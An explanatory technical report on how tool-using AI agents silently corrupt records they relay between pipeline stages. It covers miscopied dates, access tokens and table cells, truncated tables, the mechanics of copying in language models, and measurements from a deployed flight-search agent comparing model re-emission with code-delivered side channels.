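# Silent data corruption by tool-using AI agents: how records change between pipeline stages

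## What it means for an agent to alter a record in transit

Silent data corruption by an AI agent is a change the agent makes to data it has received that raises no error and leaves the data well formed and plausible. An agent here is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that the model can call tools (a flight search, an order database, a payment service) and act on the results. The data usually comes as records. Each record describes one item, such as a flight or an order, and is made up of fields, which are named values such as a date. Typically, a tool returns correct records, and the agent changes a digit or drops a row while passing them to a user or another agent.

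Engineers applied the term "silent data corruption" to hardware long before they applied it to language models. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), a paper from Facebook, describes faults that a processor's own error reporting does not catch and that later cause problems in applications. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) defines the hardware case by its symptom, a program that ends normally, with no error indication, but produces different output from an error-free run. Agents show the same symptom, but faulty chips are not the cause.

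### The tool-call loop

A language model only produces text, and a tool call is text in an agreed format. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, carries out the call. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, describes the loop between them roughly as follows.

1. The harness sends the model the user's message and a list of the available tools, with the inputs each one accepts.
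2. The model writes a request: the name of a tool and its arguments, usually in JSON, a plain-text format for named values.
3. The harness reads the request, runs the operation and receives the result, the tool output.
4. The harness sends the model the whole conversation again, now with the tool output added to it.
5. The model writes the next message, which is either another request (back to step 2) or an answer.

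Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers. The results of these tools also go back to the model before the developer's program receives a response. *How it works*, from the data-science software company Posit, warns against the common misconception that the model itself executes the tool and returns the result.

A record can change when the model copies it into a new message. At step 3, the harness holds the tool output exactly as the tool sent it. At step 4, the output enters the model's context, the text the model reads before it writes. If the next message has to contain the order number and the date, the model must write them out again. It does this the way it writes everything else, by generating tokens, which are pieces of text a few characters long. At each position, it computes a probability for every token it could produce, and the software running it picks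 one. An order number in the context makes the same number very likely in the output, but not certain.

Re-emission means relaying data by generating it again, token by token. When code copies a record, it moves the bytes, and the eightieth field is no harder to copy than the first. A model that re-emits fifty records of fifteen fields has to choose several thousand tokens, and any of those choices can be wrong. Models also generate the arguments they pass to tools. If an agent looks up an order with one tool and cancels it with another, the model generates the order number in the second request, so an error there reaches a working system before any person has read it.

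Developers mostly get this arrangement by default. Hoang (2026), in *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, surveyed agent frameworks, the software libraries used to build agents, including those from LangChain, Microsoft and OpenAI. Every framework surveyed either returned the tool's result to the model to write out again or left developers to build a way around that step.

### An order that passes through three stages

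A hypothetical wholesaler has a three-stage pipeline with a separate agent for each stage. The first agent looks up orders, the second prepares them for dispatch, and the third books deliveries. A customer wants goods on 3 February 2027. The first agent retrieves the order from the database and passes the record on correctly. The second agent adds a note about access to the customer's site, but when it writes the record out again, it swaps the day and the month, changing the date to 2 March 2027.

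```
received:  {"order_id": "PO-48213", "deliver_by": "2027-02-03", "amount": 1840.00}
relayed:   {"order_id": "PO-48213", "deliver_by": "2027-03-02", "amount": 1840.00}
```

The third agent books a van for 2 March through the carrier's booking system and gets a confirmation number. The goods will arrive 27 days late, and all of the wholesaler's checks show success.

A web service sends back a status code, a number that shows whether the request worked, with each response. The database sent one for the lookup and the carrier sent one for the booking. Both were accurate, since the database returned the right record and the carrier booked a van for the date in the request. The date changed between those two calls, while the second agent was writing a message. No status code covers the change because the agent called no service at that point.

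The next check compares the message with a schema, which lists the required fields and the type of each, here a text, a date and a number. The value 2 March passes because it is a valid date. Developers often also use constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the required format. Hoang points out that this guarantees the format of the output but not its content, so when an agent corrupts a value, "validators see valid JSON". With constrained decoding, the message would almost certainly have passed the schema check whatever date the second agent wrote.

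Date checks catch some day-month swaps. Any date check would reject a swapped 17 February, for example, because its month would be 17. But 144 dates in a year have a day number of 12 or less. Twelve of those, such as 2 February, stay the same after a swap. The other 132, more than a third of the year, become a different valid date, so the error is silent.

The log correctly records that each stage ran and finished. If the harness stores full messages, the log also contains both dates, the right one in the database's response and the wrong one in the second agent's message, but nothing in an ordinary log compares them. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) says that silent failures in data work "look like normal completions". Its examples are computation mistakes, such as a query that runs cleanly but groups by the wrong key. An operator scrolling through the log of the wholesaler's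 pipeline would likewise see what looks like a normal completion.

*Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) studies how the code between a model and a tool can change a request in transit. It defines the intended action as the request the model wrote, which is sensible because it separates faults in the code from faults in the model. But a tool that uses this definition to find gaps between intention and execution can miss a swap the model made when writing the request, so it would count the booking for 2 March as a perfect match.

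The third agent sees only what the second one sent. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) set up relays of this kind, with each agent working from the previous message alone, and calls such a wrong value a "redundancy-free leaf error", meaning that nothing else in the message implies the right one. Here, the order number and the amount are compatible with either date. If the record had also included the weekday, Wednesday, the third agent could have checked the date against it, because 2 March 2027 is a Tuesday.

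### Altered, missing, invented, or wrong from the start

A wrong date at the third stage may not be the second agent's error, because someone may have entered it incorrectly in the database. To tell which happened, one has to compare the tool output with both the facts and the relayed message.

| Case | The facts | Tool output | Relayed message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering a correct value | deliver by 3 February | 3 February | 2 March |
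| Truncation | 50 open orders | 50 orders | 41 orders, headed "all open orders" |
| Fabrication | no carrier chosen yet | no carrier field | the name of a carrier |
| Faithful relay of a wrong value | deliver by 3 February | 2 March | 2 March |

When an agent alters, truncates or fabricates a value, the last two columns differ, and a program that kept the tool output can detect the difference without knowing anything about the customer. If the agent instead faithfully relays a wrong value, the two columns agree, so comparing them won't reveal the error. Correcting the date then requires information from outside the pipeline.

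In the rest of this report, silent data corruption means that an agent alters or truncates data that a tool returned correctly. Fabrication often turns up in the same experiments, but it seems to have a different trigger. In Hoang's travel agent, the model invented whole tables only when the data had never reached it, while corruption occurred when it re-emitted data it had received. Attacks, in which someone plants false text in a tool's output to steer the agent, are a separate subject.

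*ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of errors that models make after a correct tool call, and it draws similar distinctions under other names. "Answer Mismatch" is a value that the tool output contradicts, "Overgeneration" is added content that the output doesn't support, and "Undergeneration" is the omission of something the user's question required. Undergeneration is narrower than truncation, which covers any dropped row, because a later pipeline stage might need a row that the current question did not. The boundaries between the classes are also not always clear. When people checked 500 of the dataset's examples, they generally agreed on which passage was wrong, but most of their disagreements over added and omitted content were about which class the error belonged to.

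Changes to identifiers can also be hard to classify. Suppose the second agent had turned PO-48213 into PO-48231. A program that pairs records by order number would then find one order missing and one that no tool ever returned, so a single pair of transposed digits would look like a truncation plus a fabrication. The transposition would be obvious in a single record but harder to spot among fifty.

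Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined handovers between agents in 824 execution logs. They classified 36.8% of the errors they found as "Signal Corruption", a distorted result that later agents take as true, and 29.1% as "Data Gap", a missing detail. The 36.8% is a share of errors, so it doesn't measure how often handovers go wrong. "Signal Corruption" also includes wrong facts and unit mistakes that an agent produced by itself, so the figure doesn't measure miscopying either.

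Papers on wrong tool output use nearly the same vocabulary for the opposite situation, in which the tool returns a wrong value and an agent that repeats it has copied it accurately. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), "silent corruption" is a fault that the experimenters inject on the tool's side, so that the call succeeds and returns a value of the right type with the wrong content, such as a number changed by 20 to 60 percent or a list missing one element. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) calls such a response a silent API failure, an API being the interface through which one program calls another. *RITE* (2026), which tests e-commerce agents, uses the term "silent errors" and notes that an agent may carry one through later tool calls into what the user sees.

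*Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026), an audit of biology tools, confirmed 91 silent failures across 15 scientific databases and similar resources. It traced most of them to the tools, with 52 in the API and 25 in the wrapper, the code that adapts an API for agents. Only a handful came from the agent's reading of the output. In one borderline example, an API returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent reports them as "the records". The agent relays every row it received exactly, so if the output gave no hint of the cap, the fault lies with the tool. The small number of agent faults is weak evidence that agents relay records well, because the audit found its candidates by looking for conflicts in documentation and code. That method finds faults in tools but would seldom catch an agent swapping a date.

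### What a small error rate does to a whole table

Models copy short, familiar values well, and a developer who tries the wholesaler's pipeline on a few orders will probably see nothing wrong. The trouble comes with volume. Suppose a model copies each field correctly with probability $p$, and a table of $r$ records with $f$ fields each goes through $h$ re-emissions. If errors are independent of one another, the whole table comes through intact with probability

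$$p^{\,r \times f \times h}.$$

If $p = 0.999$, one field in a thousand is wrong after each re-emission. Fifteen fields per record is realistic, since Hoang scored flight records on a set of that size. A single record then stays correct through one re-emission with probability 0.985, so a test on one order succeeds 98 or 99 times in 100. A table of 50 such records has 750 fields, and the probability that all of them stay correct is $0.999^{750} \approx 0.47$, so more than half of all tables end up with at least one wrong value after a single pass. After five passes, the probability that a table is still correct is $0.999^{3750} \approx 0.02$.

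A more accurate model helps, but less than one might hope. If it gets one field in 10,000 wrong, the same table has a 0.93 probability of being unchanged after one pass and a 0.69 probability after five. For 99 in 100 tables to be unchanged after even one pass, the model could get no more than about one field in 75,000 wrong.

All of this assumes that every field in every pass has the same, independent chance of error. Measured errors may instead come in bunches, as when a model slips down a row and gets ten values wrong together. At the same average rate of one field in a thousand, errors in bunches of ten would leave about 93 tables in 100 intact after one pass instead of 47, but each damaged table would contain many more errors. Errors in successive passes are also linked. When Hoang's travel agent had to re-emit its records, 71.9% of turns that followed a failed turn also failed, compared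 with 31.4% of those that followed a clean one, partly because a corrupted table becomes the next turn's input.

The rate can also change from one pass to the next. Zeng had a strong model relay short briefings through six hops, or handovers from one agent to another. In most message formats, nearly all of the small loss came at the first hop, where the model turned the original prose into the required format. In a case like that, raising a single rate to the fifth power would overstate the later losses.

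Truncation does not fit the formula, because a model that stops after 41 of the 50 orders loses 135 fields at once, however accurately it copied the other 615.

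## Access tokens, identifiers and table cells copied wrongly

The clearest reports of miscopying concern strings that stop working when one character changes, because other errors, such as a wrong date, can go unnoticed for weeks. In *Agent mutating raw tool output before passing to next tool*, a post on the forum of CrewAI, a framework for building agents, a developer describes a shopping agent that pays sellers through a chain of tools. Some of these tools return a JSON Web Token (JWT), a long signed string that grants temporary access and is unrelated to the tokens a model generates. The agent has to pass the JWT to the next tool unchanged. About 5% of the time, it cut off the end, added 100 extra characters or changed a single character.

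In one run, a tool created a payment JWT, and the agent called the charging tool with the same string plus some random characters that appeared nowhere else in the run. The developer had already forbidden this twice, in the description of the agent's role ("never mutates, appends to, or truncates any tokens") and again in the task description. The post doesn't give a cause or a fix.

Two similar threads on the forum do contain suggestions. In *Base64 String Gets Altered During Crew Execution*, another developer found that an image encoded as text no longer decoded when it reached a tool. Other users suggested comparing the string inside the tool with the original, or switching to CrewAI's built-in support for images, but the thread contains no solution. The model may never have received the string, because the developer's code supplies the image in a separate setting rather than in the instruction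 text. If CrewAI ignored that setting, the model had to make up a string, which would be fabrication rather than miscopying.

In *Agent Final Answer is modified before output?*, one user recommended a more capable model, after getting much better results by switching from Anthropic's Haiku to Sonnet. Another suggestion in the thread was a simple tool that takes the finished answer and returns it directly to the user, though the model still has to write the answer out again to pass it to the tool. When someone tried this, the agent passed the tool its comments on the answer instead.

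When a log shows that a JWT changed between input and output, the harness may have changed it rather than the model. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), which identifies agents by traces of their harnesses, found that one harness, Hermes Agent, masks signed tokens in tool output before the model reads them, keeping only the first six and last four characters. Every harness it compared also shortens long output. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* examined production failures and found that log-based judgments attributed 95.1% of them to the model, although the code between the model and the tool had caused more than half. Masking or trimming could explain a shortened JWT, but neither would add 100 random characters or change just one, so the model is the more likely source of those changes.

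### Why a broken JWT is easy to notice

A JWT has three parts, separated by dots. The first gives the signing method. The second holds claims, such as who the JWT is for and when it expires. Both are JSON encoded in base64, which represents data with 64 ordinary characters, and anyone can decode them. CLI Agent Spec, a guide to command-line tools for agents, includes code to decode them and advises keeping the full JWT out of the model's context.

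The third part of a JWT is a signature, which the issuer computes from the first two parts with a secret key. A service that receives a JWT checks the signature against those two parts. If an agent has changed a character in any part, the check almost certainly fails and the service refuses the request. The corruption is therefore not silent in the strict sense, since the next service can detect it.

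Dates and prices have no signature, so an accounting system will accept 1,480.00 as readily as 1,840.00. Payment card numbers are partly protected by a final check digit, computed from the other digits, which exposes any single wrong digit and most swaps of neighbouring digits. An order number such as PO-48213 usually has no check digit.

The shopping agent may also have been miscopying prices without any tool returning an error. It would probably have done so much less often, because a price is far shorter than a JWT. If a JWT takes 300 model tokens to write and errors are independent, a 5% failure rate means about one wrong model token in 5,800. At that rate, a ten-token date would be wrong in about one of every 600 copies.

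### Misquoted cells and missing rows

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, measured how often models get table contents wrong. They define a data referencing error as a failure to locate and cite information from the input correctly, and distinguish two types. An incorrect citation is an individual value or heading that doesn't match the table, whether the model altered it by taking it from the wrong row or column or fabricated it. Omitted information, which resembles truncation, is missing content that the response should have included to be complete, such as one row in a list of all rows.

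Nine open models, most with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, answered questions about general and financial tables, checked claims against scientific tables, and described tables in words. Claude Sonnet 3.7 then checked each response for data referencing errors, using the correct answer to the question. Without that answer, it could be misled. In one case, it accepted a response that gave the Soviet Union seven silver medals, although the 7 was in the gold column. Three annotators checked 100 of the judgments it made with the answer and found 92.67% of them correct on average.

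The results below are for WTQ, a set of questions about general tables.

| Model | Responses with at least one error (%) | Share of those with a correct final answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.71 | 38.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.04 | 46.89 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.18 | 46.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.56 | 23.85 |
| Table-R1-Zero-7B | 19.29 | 35.08 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.52 | 32.99 |
| Distill-Llama-8B | 37.96 | 35.96 |
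| Distill-Qwen-7B | 46.04 | 26.90 |
| Llama4-Scout | 46.48 | 30.66 |

These rates are per response, and a response with long reasoning may quote dozens of cells, so 14% is compatible with a much lower error rate per cell. Almost half of Qwen3-8B's faulty responses still ended in the right answer (last column), so a test that scored only final answers would have missed the errors in them. In a pipeline that passes on the whole table, those errors would reach the next stage.

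Some obvious remedies did little to reduce errors. Explicitly telling Qwen3-8B not to omit, miscite or fabricate anything lowered its error rate from 14.04% to 12.50%. Table format made a small difference, with error rates of 14.04% for JSON, 14.34% for Markdown and 17.54% for comma-separated values. Table-R1-Zero-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on table tasks, was more accurate than the original model (76.10% against 43.32%) but had a slightly higher error rate.

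Adding a critic, a second model that checks a response piece by piece, did help. When the critic finds an error, the first model rewrites that piece, with a limit of eight tries. Yang and colleagues used Sonnet 3.7 as the critic and gave it the correct answers, which raised accuracy by 0.43 to 11.96 percentage points, depending on the model and the tables. Because the answers aren't available in practice, they also trained a small critic that works without them. On WTQ, this critic cut the share of faulty responses from 46.04% to 30.59% for Distill-Qwen-7B and from 14.04% to 10.08% for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy rose by 4.54 and 1.11 points, respectively.

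About two thirds of the faulty responses remained even in the better case. But a second attempt often succeeds, which suggests that many of these errors are slips by a model that can read the table.

### How a model finds its place in a string

Copying starts with a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into pieces, called tokens, from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often a single token, but the tokenizer cuts an identifier wherever pieces from its vocabulary happen to occur. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an OpenAI tokenizer turns 300 letter b's into 75 tokens of four letters each, and 302 b's into the same 75 tokens plus one token of two letters. One extra token can therefore add four characters, and one wrong token can change several.

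The model then has to find the next token in the source. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to do this. To copy by position, the model works out that the next token is, say, the 212th and fetches the 212th token of the source. To copy by context, it finds where the last few tokens of its copy appear in the source and writes the token that follows them there.

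Copying by context works well until the same sequence occurs twice. Suppose a table contains the order numbers PO-48213 and PO-48297, and the model has just written "PO-482". Both orders match, so the model needs to use more of the surrounding row to choose correctly between 13 and 97. JWTs from one issuer often begin identically too. If several are in the context, a model could start copying one and continue with another, although this wouldn't explain the CrewAI case, where the extra characters didn't appear anywhere else in the run.

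There is direct evidence that small models mix both methods. Wen and colleagues trained one on strings made from two symbols and examined its attention, which is how a model draws on earlier tokens. Some attention went to markers around the source string, as copying by position would require, and some followed matching sequences. In a failed copy of 100 symbols, the last layer also attended to wrong tokens near the correct ones, at regular intervals.

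They then trained larger language models that differed only in how they represent position. The standard method, RoPE, numbers tokens in one sequence. The alternative, 2D-RoPE, gives each token a line number and a place in its line, so a source token and its copy can share a column. They trained both versions on strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of two-symbol strings that the models with 1.4 billion parameters copied exactly.

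| Position method | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 99.6 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2D-RoPE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 61.8 |

This is good evidence that these models can copy exactly only as far as they can keep track of position. The claim that large commercial models use a mixture of two methods is a conjecture based on their behaviour, since nobody in this study looked inside them.

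### Random keys and repetitive strings

Once the model has found its place, the correct token still has to score higher than every other token. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, measured the gap, which they call the source margin:

$$\Delta = o[x] - \max_{v \neq x} o[v].$$

Here $x$ is the correct next token and $o[v]$ is the model's raw score for token $v$. In Qwen3-8B, most correctly copied tokens had a large positive margin. Errors inside a string typically occurred where the margin fell slightly below zero. In one random key, the model wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv" and copied everything around it correctly.

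These errors occurred at temperature zero, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token. Developers often choose this setting to make a model more predictable, but it can't prevent them. The wrong token already has the highest score, so the model will tend to make the same mistake every time.

The next table shows how often models exactly copied random strings and contract clauses. The strings look like the private keys programmers use to log in to servers. For the clauses, the model had to find the requested one and return it in a JSON-style structure.

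| Model | Random keys (%) | Contract clauses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 42.80 | 19.15 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.60 | 5.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.20 | 16.31 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 78.40 | 41.84 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 81.20 | 33.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.20 | 56.03 |

In the contract test, a copy with no garbled text still failed if it stopped too early or ran past the end of the clause, so the low scores don't mean that models garble legal text half the time or more. Extra training on this task raised Ministral-8B from 19.15% to 98.58%, so much of the difficulty was probably in learning what to return and where to stop. Copying random keys is closer to the JWT problem, and scores on that task differ widely between models.

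Zhang and colleagues also built CopyGen, an add-on that recognises when a model is copying, proposes a stretch of the source and corrects the margin at each token. On random keys, it raised copying accuracy to 100% for Ministral-8B and 90.4% for Qwen3-8B. It needs access to the model's internal scores and states, so developers who use a model only through a company's API can't add it themselves.

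Large models now copy random text almost perfectly. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 to copy strings of 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 lowercase letters, with 50 trials for each length and type of string. The models made few errors on random strings of any length, but they sometimes failed to copy long runs of the same letter. When asked for 300 b's, Qwen3.5 once produced 79,984 characters. It also returned 112 empty answers across the experiment, none of them for random strings.

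When a model copies a run of identical letters, nothing in the run shows where to stop. Guo and colleagues proved that, for one class of models, rounding can make this problem unavoidable. After enough identical tokens, adding another no longer changes the scores for the next token, so a model that hasn't stopped by then keeps going. The proof doesn't cover models with rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which most leading models use, but small RoPE models also failed on such strings in the team's experiments.

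Real data can be repetitive, as in a status column with "open" in every row. In June 2026, Wen and colleagues tested how accurately GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus copy repetitive data. The models had to rewrite 200 to 500 simulated measurements, which repeated in cycles of two to ten values, as a Python list. They also copied two-symbol strings of 128 to 4,095 units. All five failed on a substantial fraction of inputs, and accuracy fell with length, often to well below 50%. In a separate test of three of the models, with the length fixed at 1,000, accuracy fell as the strings became more repetitive.

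An omission in the table study may have a similar cause. Qwen3-8B had to count first places in a table of 20 cycling results, but it listed only 19 rows. The missing row was in a run of seven consecutive first places, which the model wrote out as six. It checked its list several times and got six each time.

### Neighbouring cells, familiar values and unrequested tidying

In another example from Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B gives a Turkish–English translation score as 0.704 where the table has 0.714. The model probably read from the next column, for Chinese–English, rather than getting one digit wrong. That column contains 0.704, and a second wrong score in the same passage, 0.744 instead of 0.762, also matches it. Similarly, Hoang's travel agent combined parts of different flight numbers. The reason for such mix-ups is less clear. In preliminary tests, Yang and colleagues found fewer errors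 when they increased a model's attention to the table just before it quoted a value, but they didn't test this on a larger scale.

Models may also replace rare values with common ones. A token's score depends on both the source text and what the model learned in training about which text usually comes next, so a customer called Jonh could become John, and a price of 19.89 could become 19.99. This is a conjecture, because none of the copying experiments above compared common and rare values of the same kind. The "IPv" error goes in the opposite direction, since "IPv" is the familiar spelling, used in the names of the internet standards IPv4 and IPv6.

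Models can also change data by reformatting it rather than miscopying it. They learn to write answers that people find readable, and they may apply the same style to data meant for a program. The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. In *AI Agent*, a thread on the forum of the automation platform n8n, a developer complains that the model turns correct JSON from a tool into unusable text.

A model can corrupt a date or time by rewriting it in a form that looks equivalent. If a model rewrites 2027-02-03 as 03/02/2027, an American system will read it as 2 March. If it converts a delivery time of 23:30 UTC on 3 February to Paris time, the result is 00:30 on 4 February, and a later stage that assumes UTC will be an hour off.

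A customer number such as 00731 may lose its leading zeros, sometimes because of the developer's schema. JSON doesn't allow leading zeros in numbers, so if the schema declares the field as a number, the model has no valid way to keep them. Models also shorten names for readability. This is harmless in a summary, but in an order record, shortening "Northgate Supplies (Leeds) Ltd" to "Northgate Supplies" could send the goods to a different branch.

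## Flight records in a deployed travel agent

Most copying experiments use strings and tables that researchers chose for the purpose. Hoang measured copying in a working product, AwardWise's travel agent, which finds flights that people can book with loyalty points. Each booking program sets its own price in points, so the same flight can appear in several records that are otherwise nearly identical. One search can return more than a hundred records. A model that copies by context can lose its place among such similar records.

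### One table, written out once

The simpler of two studies of this product covers only the step in which the model writes out the search results. In *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents* (2026), Hoang saved real responses from two flight-data services and gave them to the agent with a fixed instruction to present the flights. The agent never saw the traveller's question and didn't have to decide which flights were suitable, so any difference between the saved responses and its answer arose when it wrote the answer.

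The 200 trials consisted of 50 searches in each of four formats. In three formats, the model wrote the table itself, as Markdown, as a block of JSON, or as JSON under a setting that forces the reply to fit a schema. In the fourth, code sent the records to the user's screen alongside the model's text, using a side channel, which is a route that bypasses that text.

The score was field fidelity, the share of relayed fields whose values match the tool output. The three model-written formats averaged between 0.87 and 0.89, with errors such as wrong times, shortened names and missing rows. None of these errors produced a warning. Forcing the reply to fit a schema did not change the average.

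The metric gives zero to any answer with the wrong number of rows, however accurate those rows are. With 50 searches per format, six truncated tables and 44 perfect ones would average 0.88. The score of 0.87 therefore doesn't show how many individual values the model altered.

On the largest results, the model finished the table under the enforced schema but took 1.5 times as long. With one of the other two formats, the answer was silently truncated, so it looked more complete than it was. With the other, the connection dropped whenever the reply reached a streaming limit, which is less serious because the user knows it happened.

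The side channel had 100% fidelity and was 3.8 times faster than Markdown. Hoang rightly describes the 100% as true "by construction", because the code copied the same records that the scoring used as the correct answer.

### Follow-up questions, answered in two ways

Travellers usually follow their first search with requests such as "at least 2 seats" and "only afternoon departures", and each request changes the table. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, the larger study, compares two versions of the agent on such conversations.

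In the version that AwardWise runs, the main agent calls a search sub-agent much as it would call a tool. The sub-agent finds the flights, and code saves the records in the session's storage. When the traveller asks for at least two seats, the main agent turns the request into the filter `min_seats=2`. Ordinary code then applies the filter to the saved records and sends the matching rows through a side channel, so the model never writes the table.

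In the comparison version, the model receives all the records in its context, filters them itself to match the request, and writes out the results in its reply. If the traveller then narrows the request, the model filters the records and writes out the results again.

Hoang built the comparison version from a copy of the production agent with four changes:

- new instructions for the main agent, without the parts that assumed a filter tool or the side-channel display;
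- no filter tools;
- code that inserts the saved records where the sub-agent would have written its own summary;
- no output schema on the sub-agent, because the schema would have stripped those records out again.

The third change favours re-emission. In a real agent of this design, the sub-agent would have written the records out for the main agent and might have corrupted them. Hoang replaced that handover with an exact copy, so the study measures only what the main agent does with intact records. It gives no rate for corruption between agents, which is what went wrong in the wholesaler's pipeline.

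Both versions used Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model the product uses, with the same settings and the same saved data, which held 9,809 records from 408 searches on 36 routes. Hoang wrote 24 dialogues and ran each three times per version, which gave 339 scored turns per version. A turn is one request and the agent's reply.

### Computing the correct table

Since every scored request was a filter, a sort or something similar, a program could compute the right answer. Hoang specified the correct settings for each turn in advance and ran the product's filter code on the saved records. The number of rows it returned also had to match a count Hoang had derived by hand from the data.

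Some requests were removed because they had no single right answer. For example, "Which day is cheapest?" could mean the day with the lowest single fare or the lowest average fare, in points or in cash. When a request set a limit close to values in the data, Hoang placed the limit between two of those values so that "below" and "up to" would select the same flights.

Each record has fifteen scored fields, including the flight number, the booking program, the price in points, the departure time and the remaining seats. Suppose the correct table has $n$ rows, the agent shows $m$ rows, and $c$ of the values match. The field fidelity of the turn is then

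$$F = \begin{cases} \dfrac{c}{15n} & \text{if } m = n,\\[2ex] 0 & \text{if } m \neq n. \end{cases}$$

The zero is defensible for this product, because a traveller who sees 41 of 42 flights may be missing the cheapest one. But a table missing one row gets the same score as a table missing eighty. Hoang therefore also calculated a partial-credit score by pairing the rows in the answer with their counterparts in the correct table and comparing only those pairs.

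### Results over 339 turns

| | Re-emission | Side channel |
|---|---|---|
| Turns fully correct (%) | 45.7 | 92.3 |
| Partial-credit fidelity (%) | 82.7 | 98.2 |
| Sorted tables in exactly the right order (%) | 51.8 | 94.2 |
| Average time per turn (seconds) | 31.7 | 4.9 |

The gap in fully correct turns is 46.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 35.7 to 57.1. The interval is wide because there were only 24 dialogues, and Hoang resampled whole dialogues rather than individual turns. This was the cautious choice, since turns in the same dialogue share a route and often a table.

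Most failures were missing or wrongly selected rows, and changed values were much rarer. In a separate set of dialogues that varied table size, Hoang checked all 99 failed re-emission turns by hand, and 96 had a partial-credit score of about 1. Those answers listed real flights with correct details, but too few or too many of them.

Partial credit doesn't penalize missing rows, so truncation can't explain why re-emission averaged only 82.7% on that score. Some of the shortfall probably comes from runs where the search never started and the model invented flights, which match nothing in the correct table. A search failed to start in 11 of the 72 re-emission runs. Excluding them raises the share of fully correct turns only to 47.4%, so they explain little of the main gap.

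The low score for re-emission reflects filtering as well as copying. The model had to judge which of perhaps a hundred flights met the request and then write those flights out, whereas code did both in the side-channel version. When a flight is missing from the model's table, we can't tell from the answer whether the model misread its seat count or skipped it while writing. The 200 single-pass trials are a better measure of copying alone because they required no filtering. Their average of 0.87 to 0.89 suggests that filtering accounts for a good part of the failures in the dialogues, though the two studies used different data and their scores aren't directly comparable.

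### From five rows to a hundred

To test how much table size matters, Hoang delivered only the first 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 rows of a saved search result and asked one filter question. Hoang ran 18 turns at each size, three on each of six routes.

| Rows delivered | Re-emission, turns correct | Side channel, turns correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 of 18 (83%) | 18 of 18 |
| 10 | 13 of 18 (72%) | 18 of 18 |
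| 25 | 8 of 18 (44%) | 18 of 18 |
| 50 | 7 of 18 (39%) | 18 of 18 |
| 100 | 1 of 18 (6%) | 18 of 18 |

The decline is clear, but its exact shape is uncertain because a single turn accounts for almost six percentage points here.

Up to 25 rows, the figures are close to what independent errors would produce. If five rows all come through intact 83% of the time and every row carries the same independent risk, 10 rows should come through intact 69% of the time and 25 rows 40% of the time, close to the measured 72% and 44%. At 50 rows, the same calculation gives 16%, well below the measured 39%. The match at small sizes is weak evidence that the errors were independent, because the typical failure was truncation rather than scattered errors in individual rows.

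On the route from Frankfurt to Bangkok, for example, 42 of the first 100 flights met the request. In three runs, the model listed 20, 30 and 34 of them. On smaller tables, it sometimes stopped just short and gave a count that didn't match the rows, with 12 flights stated above a table of 11, or 19 above a table of 18. A program that compared the stated count with the number of rows would have caught both of these errors.

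In another set of dialogues, Hoang varied only the travel date, which changes how many flights a search finds. Each size below is the number of rows in the correct answer to the first filter request.

| Route | Rows | Re-emission, turns correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt–Bangkok | 9 | 92 |
| Frankfurt–Bangkok | 74 | 0 |
| Frankfurt–Bangkok | 194 | 8 |
| Chicago–Tokyo | 11 | 75 |
| Chicago–Tokyo | 70 | 17 |
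| Chicago–Tokyo | 174 | 0 |

Across all routes in this set, the side channel was correct in 238 of 240 turns. The two incorrect turns came from a single run in which no flights reached the session's storage.

In the Frankfurt–Bangkok dialogues, the model's accuracy depended on the size of the table it was working on. It is unlikely that the large table did harm by filling the context with so much text that the model lost track of everything. Each dialogue also contained a second search with only 16 flights to list, and in the dialogues where the model scored zero on the 194-row table, it still got 9 of 10 turns on the 16-row table right.

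Claude Haiku 4.5 got 64.7% of re-emission turns right in a three-dialogue pilot with small tables, and 27.1% over the full set.

### How 74 flights became 55 and then 45

One dialogue shows how a truncated table affects the next answer. The traveller asks for economy award flights from Frankfurt to Bangkok on 14 October 2026, and the search returns 103 records. Two filter requests follow.

| Request | Rows in the correct answer | Rows in the model's answer |
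|---|---|---|
| "At least 2 seats please" | 74 | 55 |
| "Only afternoon departures" | 11 | 45 |

The 55 flights in the first answer are all real and correctly formatted, and nothing on the screen suggests that 19 others are missing. For the second request, the model filters the 55 flights it wrote instead of the 74 it should have found, so the second answer also omits any afternoon flights among the missing 19.

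That explains only part of the second error. The product defines afternoon departures as those from 12:00 to 17:59, and only 11 of the 74 flights leave in that period. At least 34 of the 45 flights shown should therefore have been left out. The model started from an incomplete table of 55 rows, but it also applied the new filter incorrectly, since a correct filter on those rows would have returned at most 11 flights.

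In the side-channel version, the agent goes back to the records saved after the search to handle the second request, so it could have answered that request correctly even if it had used a wrong filter for the first one.

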